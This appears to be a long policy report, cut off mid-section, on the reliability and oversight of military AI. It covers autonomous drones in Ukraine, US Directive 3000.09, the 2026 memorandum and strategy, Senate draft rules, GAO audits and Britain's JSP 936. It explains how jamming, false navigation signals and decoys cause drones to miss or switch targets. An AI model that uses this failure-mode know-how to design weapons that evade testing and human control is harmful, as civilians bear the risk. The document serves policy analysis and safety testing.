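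The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the Russian drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, with terrain images and code that showed what kinds of target the software could recognise. Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, and The Times did not publish pictures of the drone that killed the three people. But its reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, as The Insider reports.

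Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was to pick out propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching them, so mistaken recognition doesn't seem to have caused these deaths. A person chose a place full of civilians, and the navigation failure determined which of them died. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up gas tanks at the same petrol station.

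### How often the drones hit

According to the most quoted figures, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), as cited in Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Steckler adds that the strikes are still imprecise, so a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it.

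Sources disagree on how often manually flown drones hit their targets. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the rate was 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The two figures may reflect different units, targets and amounts of jamming, and neither comes from a trial in which the same pilots flew with and without guidance.

How much a buyer saves with guidance depends on the hit rate without it. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module another $300, the price Steckler gives for one from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. With guidance and a 75% hit rate, each hit costs about $1,070. Without it, each hit costs about $3,330 at a 15% hit rate but only $1,250 at 40%. The module therefore saves about $2,260 per hit in the first case and $180 in the second.

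Pilots also disagree about how well AI guidance works. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, one credited it with a hit about 20 km away that he thought impossible without it. Another told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and handled moving targets badly. Drone makers are more confident. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes one of them, Kokhanovskyy, as saying of the ten drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." This is a manufacturer's claim, not a measured hit rate. If it is true, the drones would also kill any civilians or friendly soldiers in the area.

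### Where the misses land

A hit rate also leaves out what happens on the other flights. Here are two invented drones, each launched 1,000 times at military lorries:

| Result | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the lorry | 600 | 900 |
| Hits open ground | 400 | 80 |
| Switches to another vehicle, such as an ambulance | 0 | 20 |

Drone B is far more reliable than Drone A but less predictable. A commander who launches Drone A knows that it will either hit its target or come down in a field, whereas any launch of Drone B might end in a strike on an ambulance.

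An army can make up for Drone A's misses by buying more drones. To hit 600 lorries, it needs 1,000 of Drone A or about 667 of Drone B. At $800 per drone, choosing Drone A costs about $266,000 more and avoids hitting about 13 other vehicles by mistake. Buying more of Drone B doesn't make up for its mistaken hits, because the extra drones also hit some wrong vehicles.

Better information could change the choice. If testers found that Drone B switched targets only when another vehicle came within 30 metres of the original target, commanders could keep it away from busy roads and use it elsewhere. Drone A is acceptable only because its misses fall in open ground. In a town, some of those 400 misses would hit homes, much as the drone in Zaporizhzhia exploded beside a petrol station.

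A drone can switch targets after locking on. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The same fault could cause a drone to hit a civilian car.

### Jamming, decoys and camouflage

An enemy can make drones less reliable and less predictable, most directly by jamming them. A jammed drone may crash, or it may still hit if it has terminal guidance. In that case the enemy has chosen when the operator stops watching, and after that nobody can call off the attack.

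False navigation signals can be worse, because they make a drone's satellite receiver calculate the wrong position. Suppose a drone is programmed to attack only inside a rectangle of farmland. If false signals shift its calculated position by three kilometres, the area it searches also shifts by three kilometres, perhaps onto a village. The drone would then attack outside the rectangle while its calculated position was still inside it.

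Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones can navigate without satellite navigation signals by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Steckler finds that this method works best at high altitude and works badly in poor visibility. Small drones that fly low have no comparable stock of reference images.

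Decoys mainly reduce reliability. Both armies put out inflatable and plywood copies of weapons. If half the howitzers in an area were plywood, a drone that recognised the shape 90% of the time but couldn't tell real guns from copies would hit a real gun on 45% of its flights. Most of its other flights would end with it hitting a decoy in a field. Smoke and camouflage are more dangerous for bystanders, because a tracker that loses its target may lock on to the next best match.

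Laboratory scores can overstate how well a model will detect targets from a drone. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. If that applied directly to a model that found 90 of 100 vehicles in the laboratory, it would find 63 from a drone. Limits on weight, power and computing cause this loss even without enemy interference. Deception can also defeat a model in ways its developers never tested. In a trial that Steckler describes, US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The trial doesn't provide a failure rate for drones, but it shows that simple disguises can take a model outside its operating conditions.

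More training may not easily fix such faults. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one fault creates another. When researchers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, the cars swerved so violently that they crashed more. A drone trained to avoid anything resembling an ambulance might likewise start to ignore military lorries of the same shape.

Better recognition also can't always separate military vehicles from civilian ones. Tanks and howitzers look distinctive, but Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use civilian vehicles for much of their transport. If a soldier and a farmer drive the same model of pick-up, even a perfect pick-up detector can't tell which one is the soldier's.

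### Obstacles to fielding, and to testing

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Most of them slow purchases without making the drones safer. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, for example, set out in 2023 to deliver thousands of drones within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, partly because responsibilities were split and purchasing committees may have lacked technical expertise.

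When a military skips testing, it discovers a weapon's failures in combat. Most of Replicator's drones were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. Steckler says that limited early testing left the Switchblade unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational test office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Two former directors of the office warned of new tools that fail when they are most needed.

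Steckler recommends modernising tests instead of abolishing them, with better test sites and teams that try to defeat the system. This seems right for drones that may lose their link. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor communications or none. A trial with a clear signal would therefore test the drone in conditions its users should not expect.

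### How groups fail

Groups of drones need their own tests. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings. American tests of uncrewed boats in 2025 suggest what can go wrong, though the faults involved control rather than the choice of targets.

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used software from Anduril when the boats rejected their commands and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that crews were towing them ashore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

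Jeans reported for Reuters that two other accidents followed that summer. In one, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. In the other, during a July test off California, one boat stalled and a second, from a different maker, hit it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and the separate autonomy software.

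Idling is sensible when a single boat has a fault, but less so when a whole group shares the fault or another boat is close behind. Testing one boat 30 times would reveal neither problem. If each boat had an independent 5% chance of stalling, a group of 30 would usually have one or two stalled boats and the rest could steer around them, but a fault in shared software can stop all of them at once.

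If six drones run the same recognition model and see the same scene, whatever makes one confuse a bus with a military lorry will probably affect the others. Testers should therefore count a group's attack as one trial, not six.

### The case for accepting failures

An army fighting for its country's survival can reasonably accept equipment that a peacetime army would reject. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that they stop using equipment if it "goes bad."

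Using a less reliable drone now can produce more hits than waiting for a better one. Suppose an army can launch 1,000 drones a month that hit 60% of the time, or wait a year for a model that hits 90% of the time. Waiting would mean giving up 7,200 hits. The better drone would add only 300 hits a month, so making up the difference would take two more years. This calculation also leaves out what engineers would have learned from the earlier drones' failures.

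The argument works best when the people who accept the risk also bear it. If a drone misses a tank, the soldiers who chose to use the drone still face the tank, so they have every reason to notice the failure and complain. A family whose car the drone hits instead never agreed to that risk and can't choose to stop using the drone. Steckler also limits the argument to cheap drones with human operators, because people still outperform fully autonomous systems and the stakes are higher when those systems fail. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

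An army can approve a drone quickly and stop using it if it proves unreliable, but only if someone sees its errors. According to Small Wars Journal, drones with little or no data link may leave no video or operator logs. An army could use such a drone for months without learning that, say, 2% of its attacks hit the wrong vehicle. Quick approval is therefore hardest to justify for drones that send nothing back, unless a second drone films the results.

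An operator with a working link to the drone may still attack civilians deliberately. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian operators watching live video have hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". Technical standards can protect civilians from a drone's mistakes, but they can't stop an operator who intends to kill civilians.

### Requirements for use without a link

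Because these drones are cheap, an army can accept a fairly low hit rate when they guide themselves to a target that an operator has marked, provided the surroundings are empty. The requirement should be much stricter for switching to a different target. Ruling out a switching rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 flights without a failure, in smoke, under jamming and with other vehicles near the target. That is about 21 flights a day for two weeks, which fits within even Ukraine's fastest approval time. The drones' low price also makes proper testing affordable, and testers can reuse them by flying them without warheads and having them pull up before impact.

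A drone that searches for its own target needs tighter limits, because each vehicle it passes is another chance of a mistake. If its errors are independent and f is the chance that it wrongly attacks any one civilian vehicle, the risk before it finds a real target adds up like this:

| Civilian vehicles passed | Chance of a wrongful attack if f is 1% | Chance if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
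| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

Cutting the number of vehicles the drone encounters from 100 to ten does about as much good as making the software ten times more accurate, and a commander can do it today by choosing a smaller area and a shorter flight. The army should have recently seen that the area was free of civilians. The drone should check its position against the terrain as well as satellite signals, and treat a disagreement between them as a reason not to attack. Its permission to attack should expire before the information about the area goes out of date, which may mean after 20 minutes near a road and several hours in a minefield.

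A drone that has lost contact should attack only types of target with no civilian counterpart, such as tanks, howitzers and air-defence radars. Attacks on pick-ups, ordinary lorries and people on foot should require an operator's decision, even though this excludes much of what both armies now attack. As with uncrewed jets, a separate safety monitor can enforce the limits on area and time but not the choice of target.

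The army also has to decide in advance what the drone does when it loses its target. Continuing towards the nearest similar object produces the most hits but also the worst mistakes. A safer rule is to abandon the attack if the tracker loses a good match for more than, say, half a second, and fly to a patch of empty ground the operator chose beforehand. Suppose 20 of every 100 drones lose their target for that long, and that without the rule 15 of them would find it again, four would hit the ground and one would hit another vehicle. The rule gives up 15 hits to prevent one wrongful attack, and an enemy can trigger it with smoke grenades. An army might reasonably let the drone keep looking for a few seconds on an empty front line, but near a road that civilians use, it should accept the lost hits.

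## United States rules: the weapons directive, the 2026 memorandum and the Senate bill

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires three senior officials to approve a drone that searches for its own targets, as Russia's V2U does, before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops can use it. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets. In 2026 the government ordered both more assurance for military AI and faster fielding of it. It had already cut most of the civilian posts in the office that independently checks weapons tests.

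### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its main principle is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a drone into an empty minefield for 20 minutes may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody sees the target before the drone hits it. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", which is a stricter rule than the one in the 2023 text.

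Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. In effect, the weapon must be predictable as well as reliable. Drone B in the section on drones, which usually hit its lorry but sometimes switched to another vehicle, would not meet this requirement.

The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Testers therefore need to check how the weapon responds to false navigation signals, which can lead a drone outside its area. The directive lists such signals among the causes of failure, along with jamming, decoys and coding errors.

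The same list includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a manufacturer can't excuse a weapon's failure by blaming its crew. Operators must be able to see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. The Patriot director who readied the launchers on 2 April 2003 apparently didn't realise what automatic mode would then do.

The directive sets no numerical test comparable to the 299 failure-free trials that would rule out a 1% failure rate. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, which is sensible, but someone still has to decide what level is acceptable. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Such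 thresholds may exist inside the department, but the directive doesn't state them.

Under the weapons directive, the standard of testing should be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended attack. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea could therefore pass with less evidence than the same gun in a city.

After the first operational tests, engineers must test each further software change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Before fielding a weapon, the department must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Both requirements are reasonable, but they conflict because each quick correction produces a version that has been tested less. The independent test office decides how much extra testing a changed system needs, which is one reason the office's staffing matters.

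### Exemptions and exclusions

The directive's strictest requirement is senior review, once before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A prototype used in operations also needs review, because the directive defines fielding as any operational use, however the weapon was purchased. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

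Several kinds of weapon don't need senior review at all. The table applies the directive's wording to the uses in the earlier sections.

| Use | Does the directive apply? | Does it require senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts forecasts, office language models, planning software | No | No |
| Software that recommends targets to people | No, unless it is part of a weapon system | No |
| Uncrewed cargo aircraft without weapons | No | No |
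| Uncrewed fighter that attacks only targets a person selected | Yes | No |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a target a person marked | Yes | No |
| Supervised air defence of a base or ship against sudden or massed attack | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches for its own targets | Yes | Yes, twice |

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is important. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it to attack a particular column of tanks, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a given model in a valley.

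The word "intended" leaves a gap. Suppose a drone's tracker switches from the marked lorry to another vehicle in 2% of attacks. The drone would still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch, even though the software in effect chose the target in those attacks. The developer would still have to test the drone, but no senior official would have to look at the results.

The exemption for air defence is also questionable. It covers weapons that fire at equipment instead of people, but that equipment can include crewed jets, and Patriot killed three friendly aviators in a role that the exemption seems to cover. The lack of time to consult anyone during an attack is the usual justification for automatic fire, and a good one, but it does little to justify skipping a review that would take place years earlier. Long experience with such defences is a better argument for the exemption,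 as long as new software resembles the old.

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that isn't a weapon. It wouldn't cover a language-model agent built to break into enemy networks, regardless of how the agent behaved. Maven most likely falls outside it too. The directive does cover software that cues or ranks targets as part of a weapon system, and a lawyer might argue that Maven qualifies because its users can order a strike from the screen that shows the targets. But Maven doesn't launch weapons itself, so the natural reading is that the directive covers the missile but not Maven's list of targets.

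It's hard to know how demanding the senior reviewers are. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review under the directive's 2012 version, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, the exemptions covered every proposal, or the reviews were secret.

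### What the 2026 memorandum adds

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum whose definitions of reliability and robustness appear in the first section. It covers much more than the directive, because it requires all AI technologies that the security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That includes Maven, ChatGPT and a program that orders engine blades.

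Because of this breadth, the same four words apply to both a parts catalogue and a missile, with no indication of how much of each quality either one needs. Reliability means performing "as required", so whether a system counts as reliable depends on who writes the requirement. If an office requires only that its summaries be readable, a model counts as reliable even if it leaves out the weak bridge on page 31.

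The documents that the memorandum orders should provide more detail. Within 120 days, by 3 October, the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Common methods would be useful because one office can now report 95% accuracy on clean data and another 95% on field data, and a commander may treat the two figures as equal. But the agencies may classify the methods, and then outsiders could not judge them. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for military and intelligence AI, if Congress provides the money.

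Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so some of the 2023 requirements may have changed.

The order worried some Democrats. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the department might start "implementing policy without actually thinking about the consequences". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is easier to justify when a weapon's failures endanger its users than when they endanger bystanders. Others think the definitions most need work. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

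The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A company may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year. The purpose of these rules is fairly clear from the dispute with Anthropic described earlier.

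This rule clearly improves predictability, because a crew that trained on one version of a model can expect to find the same version in the next battle. But it also removes a safeguard, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't disable or repair the system on its own. If a company learned one night that its latest version labels snow-covered buses as armoured vehicles, it would need to reach an official who can approve a correction or suspend the system before morning. The memorandum doesn't create an emergency contact for such cases, though agencies could write one into their contracts.

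### The January strategy and the case for speed

Five months before the memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy with a different emphasis. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) requires the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes data restrictions, contracting and hiring rules, and "test and evaluation and certification".

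Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, and the strategy makes no exception for it. As the strategy is worded, the board could therefore waive the directive's tests for a weapon, except any that Congress has separately written into law. Senior review could already be waived, but only by the deputy secretary and only for urgent military need.

Hegseth justifies this by arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He sees military AI as a race that will last for years, in which troops with models that are months or years old will face an enemy with better ones. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said that the department now treats barriers such as testing rules as operational risks.

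There is something to this. A slow approval process doesn't remove risk, because people go on using the old tool while they wait, and the old tool makes mistakes too. Suppose a targeting staff uses a model to warn of civilian sites on its lists, and 200 such sites come up each month. The current model misses 4% of them, or eight a month. A new model would probably miss only four a month, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and would miss 60. Three months of tests would reveal the fault, and the staff would miss 24 sites with the old model in the meantime. If the staff switched to the new model at once, the result would depend on how soon somebody noticed a faulty model and went back to the old one:

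| Time needed to notice the fault | Expected misses in three months if the staff switches at once | Misses if the staff tests first |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 18 | 24 |
| Two months | 24 | 24 |
| Three months | 29 | 24 |

With these invented figures, fast fielding is better only if someone would notice a bad model within about two months. An office reader sees a garbled summary within minutes, but a model that overlooks clinics is much harder to catch because the staff may never learn what was in the building. The strategy promises user feedback "within days not years" and requires measurement of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. Only the measurement of mission effect might include a count of missed clinics.

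The 30-day rule can also conflict with the directive if a weapon contains a commercial model. The directive requires tests after each change, and weapon trials can take much longer than 30 days, but the strategy includes no explicit exception for weapons.

### The Senate committee's text

Congress could settle some of these conflicts by turning policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for 2027. Liang reports that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It closely follows a bill from Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into its base text.

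The committee kept the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement and tried to make it more specific. Under its text, people must be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control. The system must supply enough data for them to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. NOTUS still found that the text gave little detail on what human judgement would look like in planning an attack.

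The requirement for manual control is hard to interpret for a jammed drone, because nobody can take control of a drone that can't receive a signal. A strict reading would rule out any weapon designed to keep attacking without a link, which is the purpose of much of the technology in Ukraine. A looser reading would accept a drone that stops its attack by itself when it loses its target or leaves its area. Congress ought to choose between these readings in the text, because otherwise Pentagon lawyers will do so one weapon at a time.

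Records of target selection would greatly help investigators. A system can save the image it analyzed, the label and score it assigned, the software version and the threshold that triggered the attack, even though a neural network has no chain of reasoning that a programmer can simply write down. Engineers could then run the same software on the same image to check whether the error recurs. A small drone usually destroys its memory on impact, so it would have to transmit the record first, or the army would have to save what it can before launch.

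The draft would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because people correct most errors before anyone dies. If a fault caused 100 wrong lock-ons in a year and operators stopped 98 of them, a list of wrongful attacks would have two entries, too few to reveal a pattern. A list of all 100 might show that 70 happened at dusk. To calculate a failure rate, the repository would also need the number of attacks in which nothing went wrong. Somebody also has to act on the entries, since the US Army had reports of Patriot near misses after the 1991 war and three people still died in 2003.

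The committee would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for verification and trials. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so only Congress could then remove tests that the board can cancel today, unless the act itself allowed waivers.

One provision would ban the Pentagon from using AI or autonomous systems, however reliable they were, for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A flat rule is easiest to defend for this use, because nobody can hold even one realistic trial of a nuclear war, so testers could never show that a system was reliable enough.

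However, the ban covers only the decision to launch. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. A president could still base the launch decision on a language model's advice or a warning system's mistaken report of incoming missiles. A human would be making the decision, but with wrong information, as the reviewers of the Minab target may have done.

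In June 2026 the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and committee provisions can change or disappear before an act becomes law. The committee wanted a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon has independently acted on a related idea. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by early December an internal memorandum had set deadlines for organising it.

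### How closely projects follow the guidance

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published that October. Most of the department's guidance on them falls under Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum sets out six tenets, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that this is "a memo" and not a department instruction, so projects can depart from it without breaking a rule.

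The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Some of the projects identify targets, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The results appear in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026):

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
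| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have a monitoring plan yet. The sample is also very small. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The six teams that had identified risks may be the most encouraging result in the table, because a team that has found no risks in a targeting tool probably hasn't looked for them.

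The answers on monitoring are the most worrying, because the case for releasing a model after only 30 days depends on monitoring it afterwards. If the officials in charge don't know whether anyone will do that, a fault could last much longer than the two months in the example above.

The division that helps projects apply the guidance can employ ten people. By February it had filled three posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The division therefore had one person for every 126 reported uses. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and clarify who does what, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

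GAO also reports that in August 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office, which includes this division, moved from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the directive and the strategy, the same under secretary reviews autonomous weapons before development and oversees their reliability thresholds, and also set up the board that can waive requirements. One official with all these duties could balance speed against safety quickly and coherently. But until a weapon is ready for fielding, the other two reviewers are the only other senior officials who speak for caution when speed and safety conflict.

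### The independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over rifles that jammed in Vietnam and an air-defence gun that failed its tests. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary. Both the directive and the Senate bill rely on it to judge whether an autonomous weapon functions as anticipated.

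Hegseth's cuts of May 2025, mentioned in the section on drones, reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The figure had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. Even so, there were 3.8 programmes per civilian post, up from 2.1 before the cuts. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the cuts don't explain the whole decline.

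The office has also lost expertise in the areas that matter most for evaluating AI weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office closed a directorate for emerging technologies and that staff told auditors about gaps in electronic warfare expertise. An evaluator who doesn't know how an enemy jams a signal may approve a drone trial with too little jamming, and the trial report would still look sound.

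The test office's oversight is thinnest in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track purchasing route meant to deliver prototypes or finished weapons within five years. As of February 2026, about 110 efforts were using this route, and only 15 were on the office's list. The directive requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons whether or not they are on that list, so any such weapons in the remaining efforts, roughly 95, must still be tested. But the service that wants the weapon would run the tests and judge the results without the office checking them. Staff in the office fear that the services could use the fast track to avoid testing that the law requires.

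Hegseth defended this kind of trade in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Accepting more risk makes sense in early test flights, like the one on which the YFQ-42A crashed, but not in the last tests before fielding. Skipping those tests increases operational risk, because troops would then discover in battle any faults that the tests would have found.

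GAO found no confirmed case of a defective weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. This is limited reassurance, because documenting defects is the test office's job, and GAO warned of "undocumented" shortfalls, which wouldn't show up as confirmed cases. According to a letter from members of the armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Pentagon had also removed all the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, which deprived outsiders of a source of evidence.

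Slow testing is nonetheless a real problem, and the Pentagon could speed up testing without waiving it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early and test in repeated short rounds, partly on digital copies of the product. The Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes and for the fast track mostly omitted these methods. If testers discover in the first month that a tracker follows the wrong vehicle, engineers can change a few lines of software, but by the third year the army may already have bought the drones. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, but all 13 were still open in March 2026.

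GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that some programmes entered the fast track with immature technology, which also delayed delivery. These programmes would have delivered sooner if they had faced a strict test at the start.

### Changes that would follow the risk

Extending one of the directive's requirements to software that nominates targets would do the most good. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior reviewers must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its data inputs, its surroundings and its use. If that rule had covered Maven, somebody would have been responsible for noticing that records of Iranian naval sites were out of date. The Pentagon could apply the rule to Maven without calling it a weapon.

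Whether a weapon needs senior review should depend on how it behaves in tests as well as on what its designers intended. If a drone switches targets more often than an agreed limit, the department should review it as an autonomous weapon until engineers correct the fault.

The Barrier Removal Board could keep its power over paperwork and over tools whose mistakes people can easily reverse. For anything that selects or recommends targets, a waiver should require a written opinion from the independent test office, name the person who will monitor the results and expire after a few months. The test office has too few people to watch every programme, so it should choose the ones where a hidden fault could kill the most people, even when they are cheap. A $500 drone, for example, will never be a major programme by cost, but an army may launch thousands of them in a month.

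## The British rule that scales checks with risk

Britain has one policy for nearly all military AI, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Riskier projects need stronger evidence and more senior approval. The policy sets no maximum failure rate for any system. Each team has to work out how reliable its own system should be and convince someone more senior. By contrast, the American weapons directive doesn't cover parts forecasts or target lists, and the 2026 memorandum lists the same four qualities for both.

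### What the policy covers and who is accountable

JSP 936 applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance video, controls autonomous vehicles, drafts courses of action or plans logistics, and to language models used in personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, as long as their output carries little risk. This exemption applies when Copilot summarises a canteen survey, but should not apply when it summarises the buildings in a village for officers who choose targets.

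Staff must label any product that AI helped to make. JSP 936 itself has a note disclosing that AI helped with its foreword and cover page. According to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces, so it's hard to know how often other staff label their work.

In JSP 936, "must" means a step is compulsory and "should" means it is recommended. For example, teams must monitor a system's performance in service, but when a system supports a risky decision, the policy only recommends that an expert also check its output. The cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that can't yet comply to plan how they will. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, but the November 2024 text still appears to be the current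 public version.

Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each organisation's board must send a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer. These officers set up governance and training but don't test or certify systems. Project leaders manage most risks themselves and pass the serious ones upwards.

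### How a project gets its rating

Before a project starts, the team must identify everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action. It then rates the risk by combining how likely each harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
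| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. That assumption is dangerous when the safeguard is a person. If the team expects reviewers to catch 98% of a tool's wrong targets but tired reviewers catch only half, 25 times as many get through as expected. Before a team counts reviewers as a safeguard, it should have to measure how many planted errors they catch.

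### A parts forecaster and a target-recognition tool

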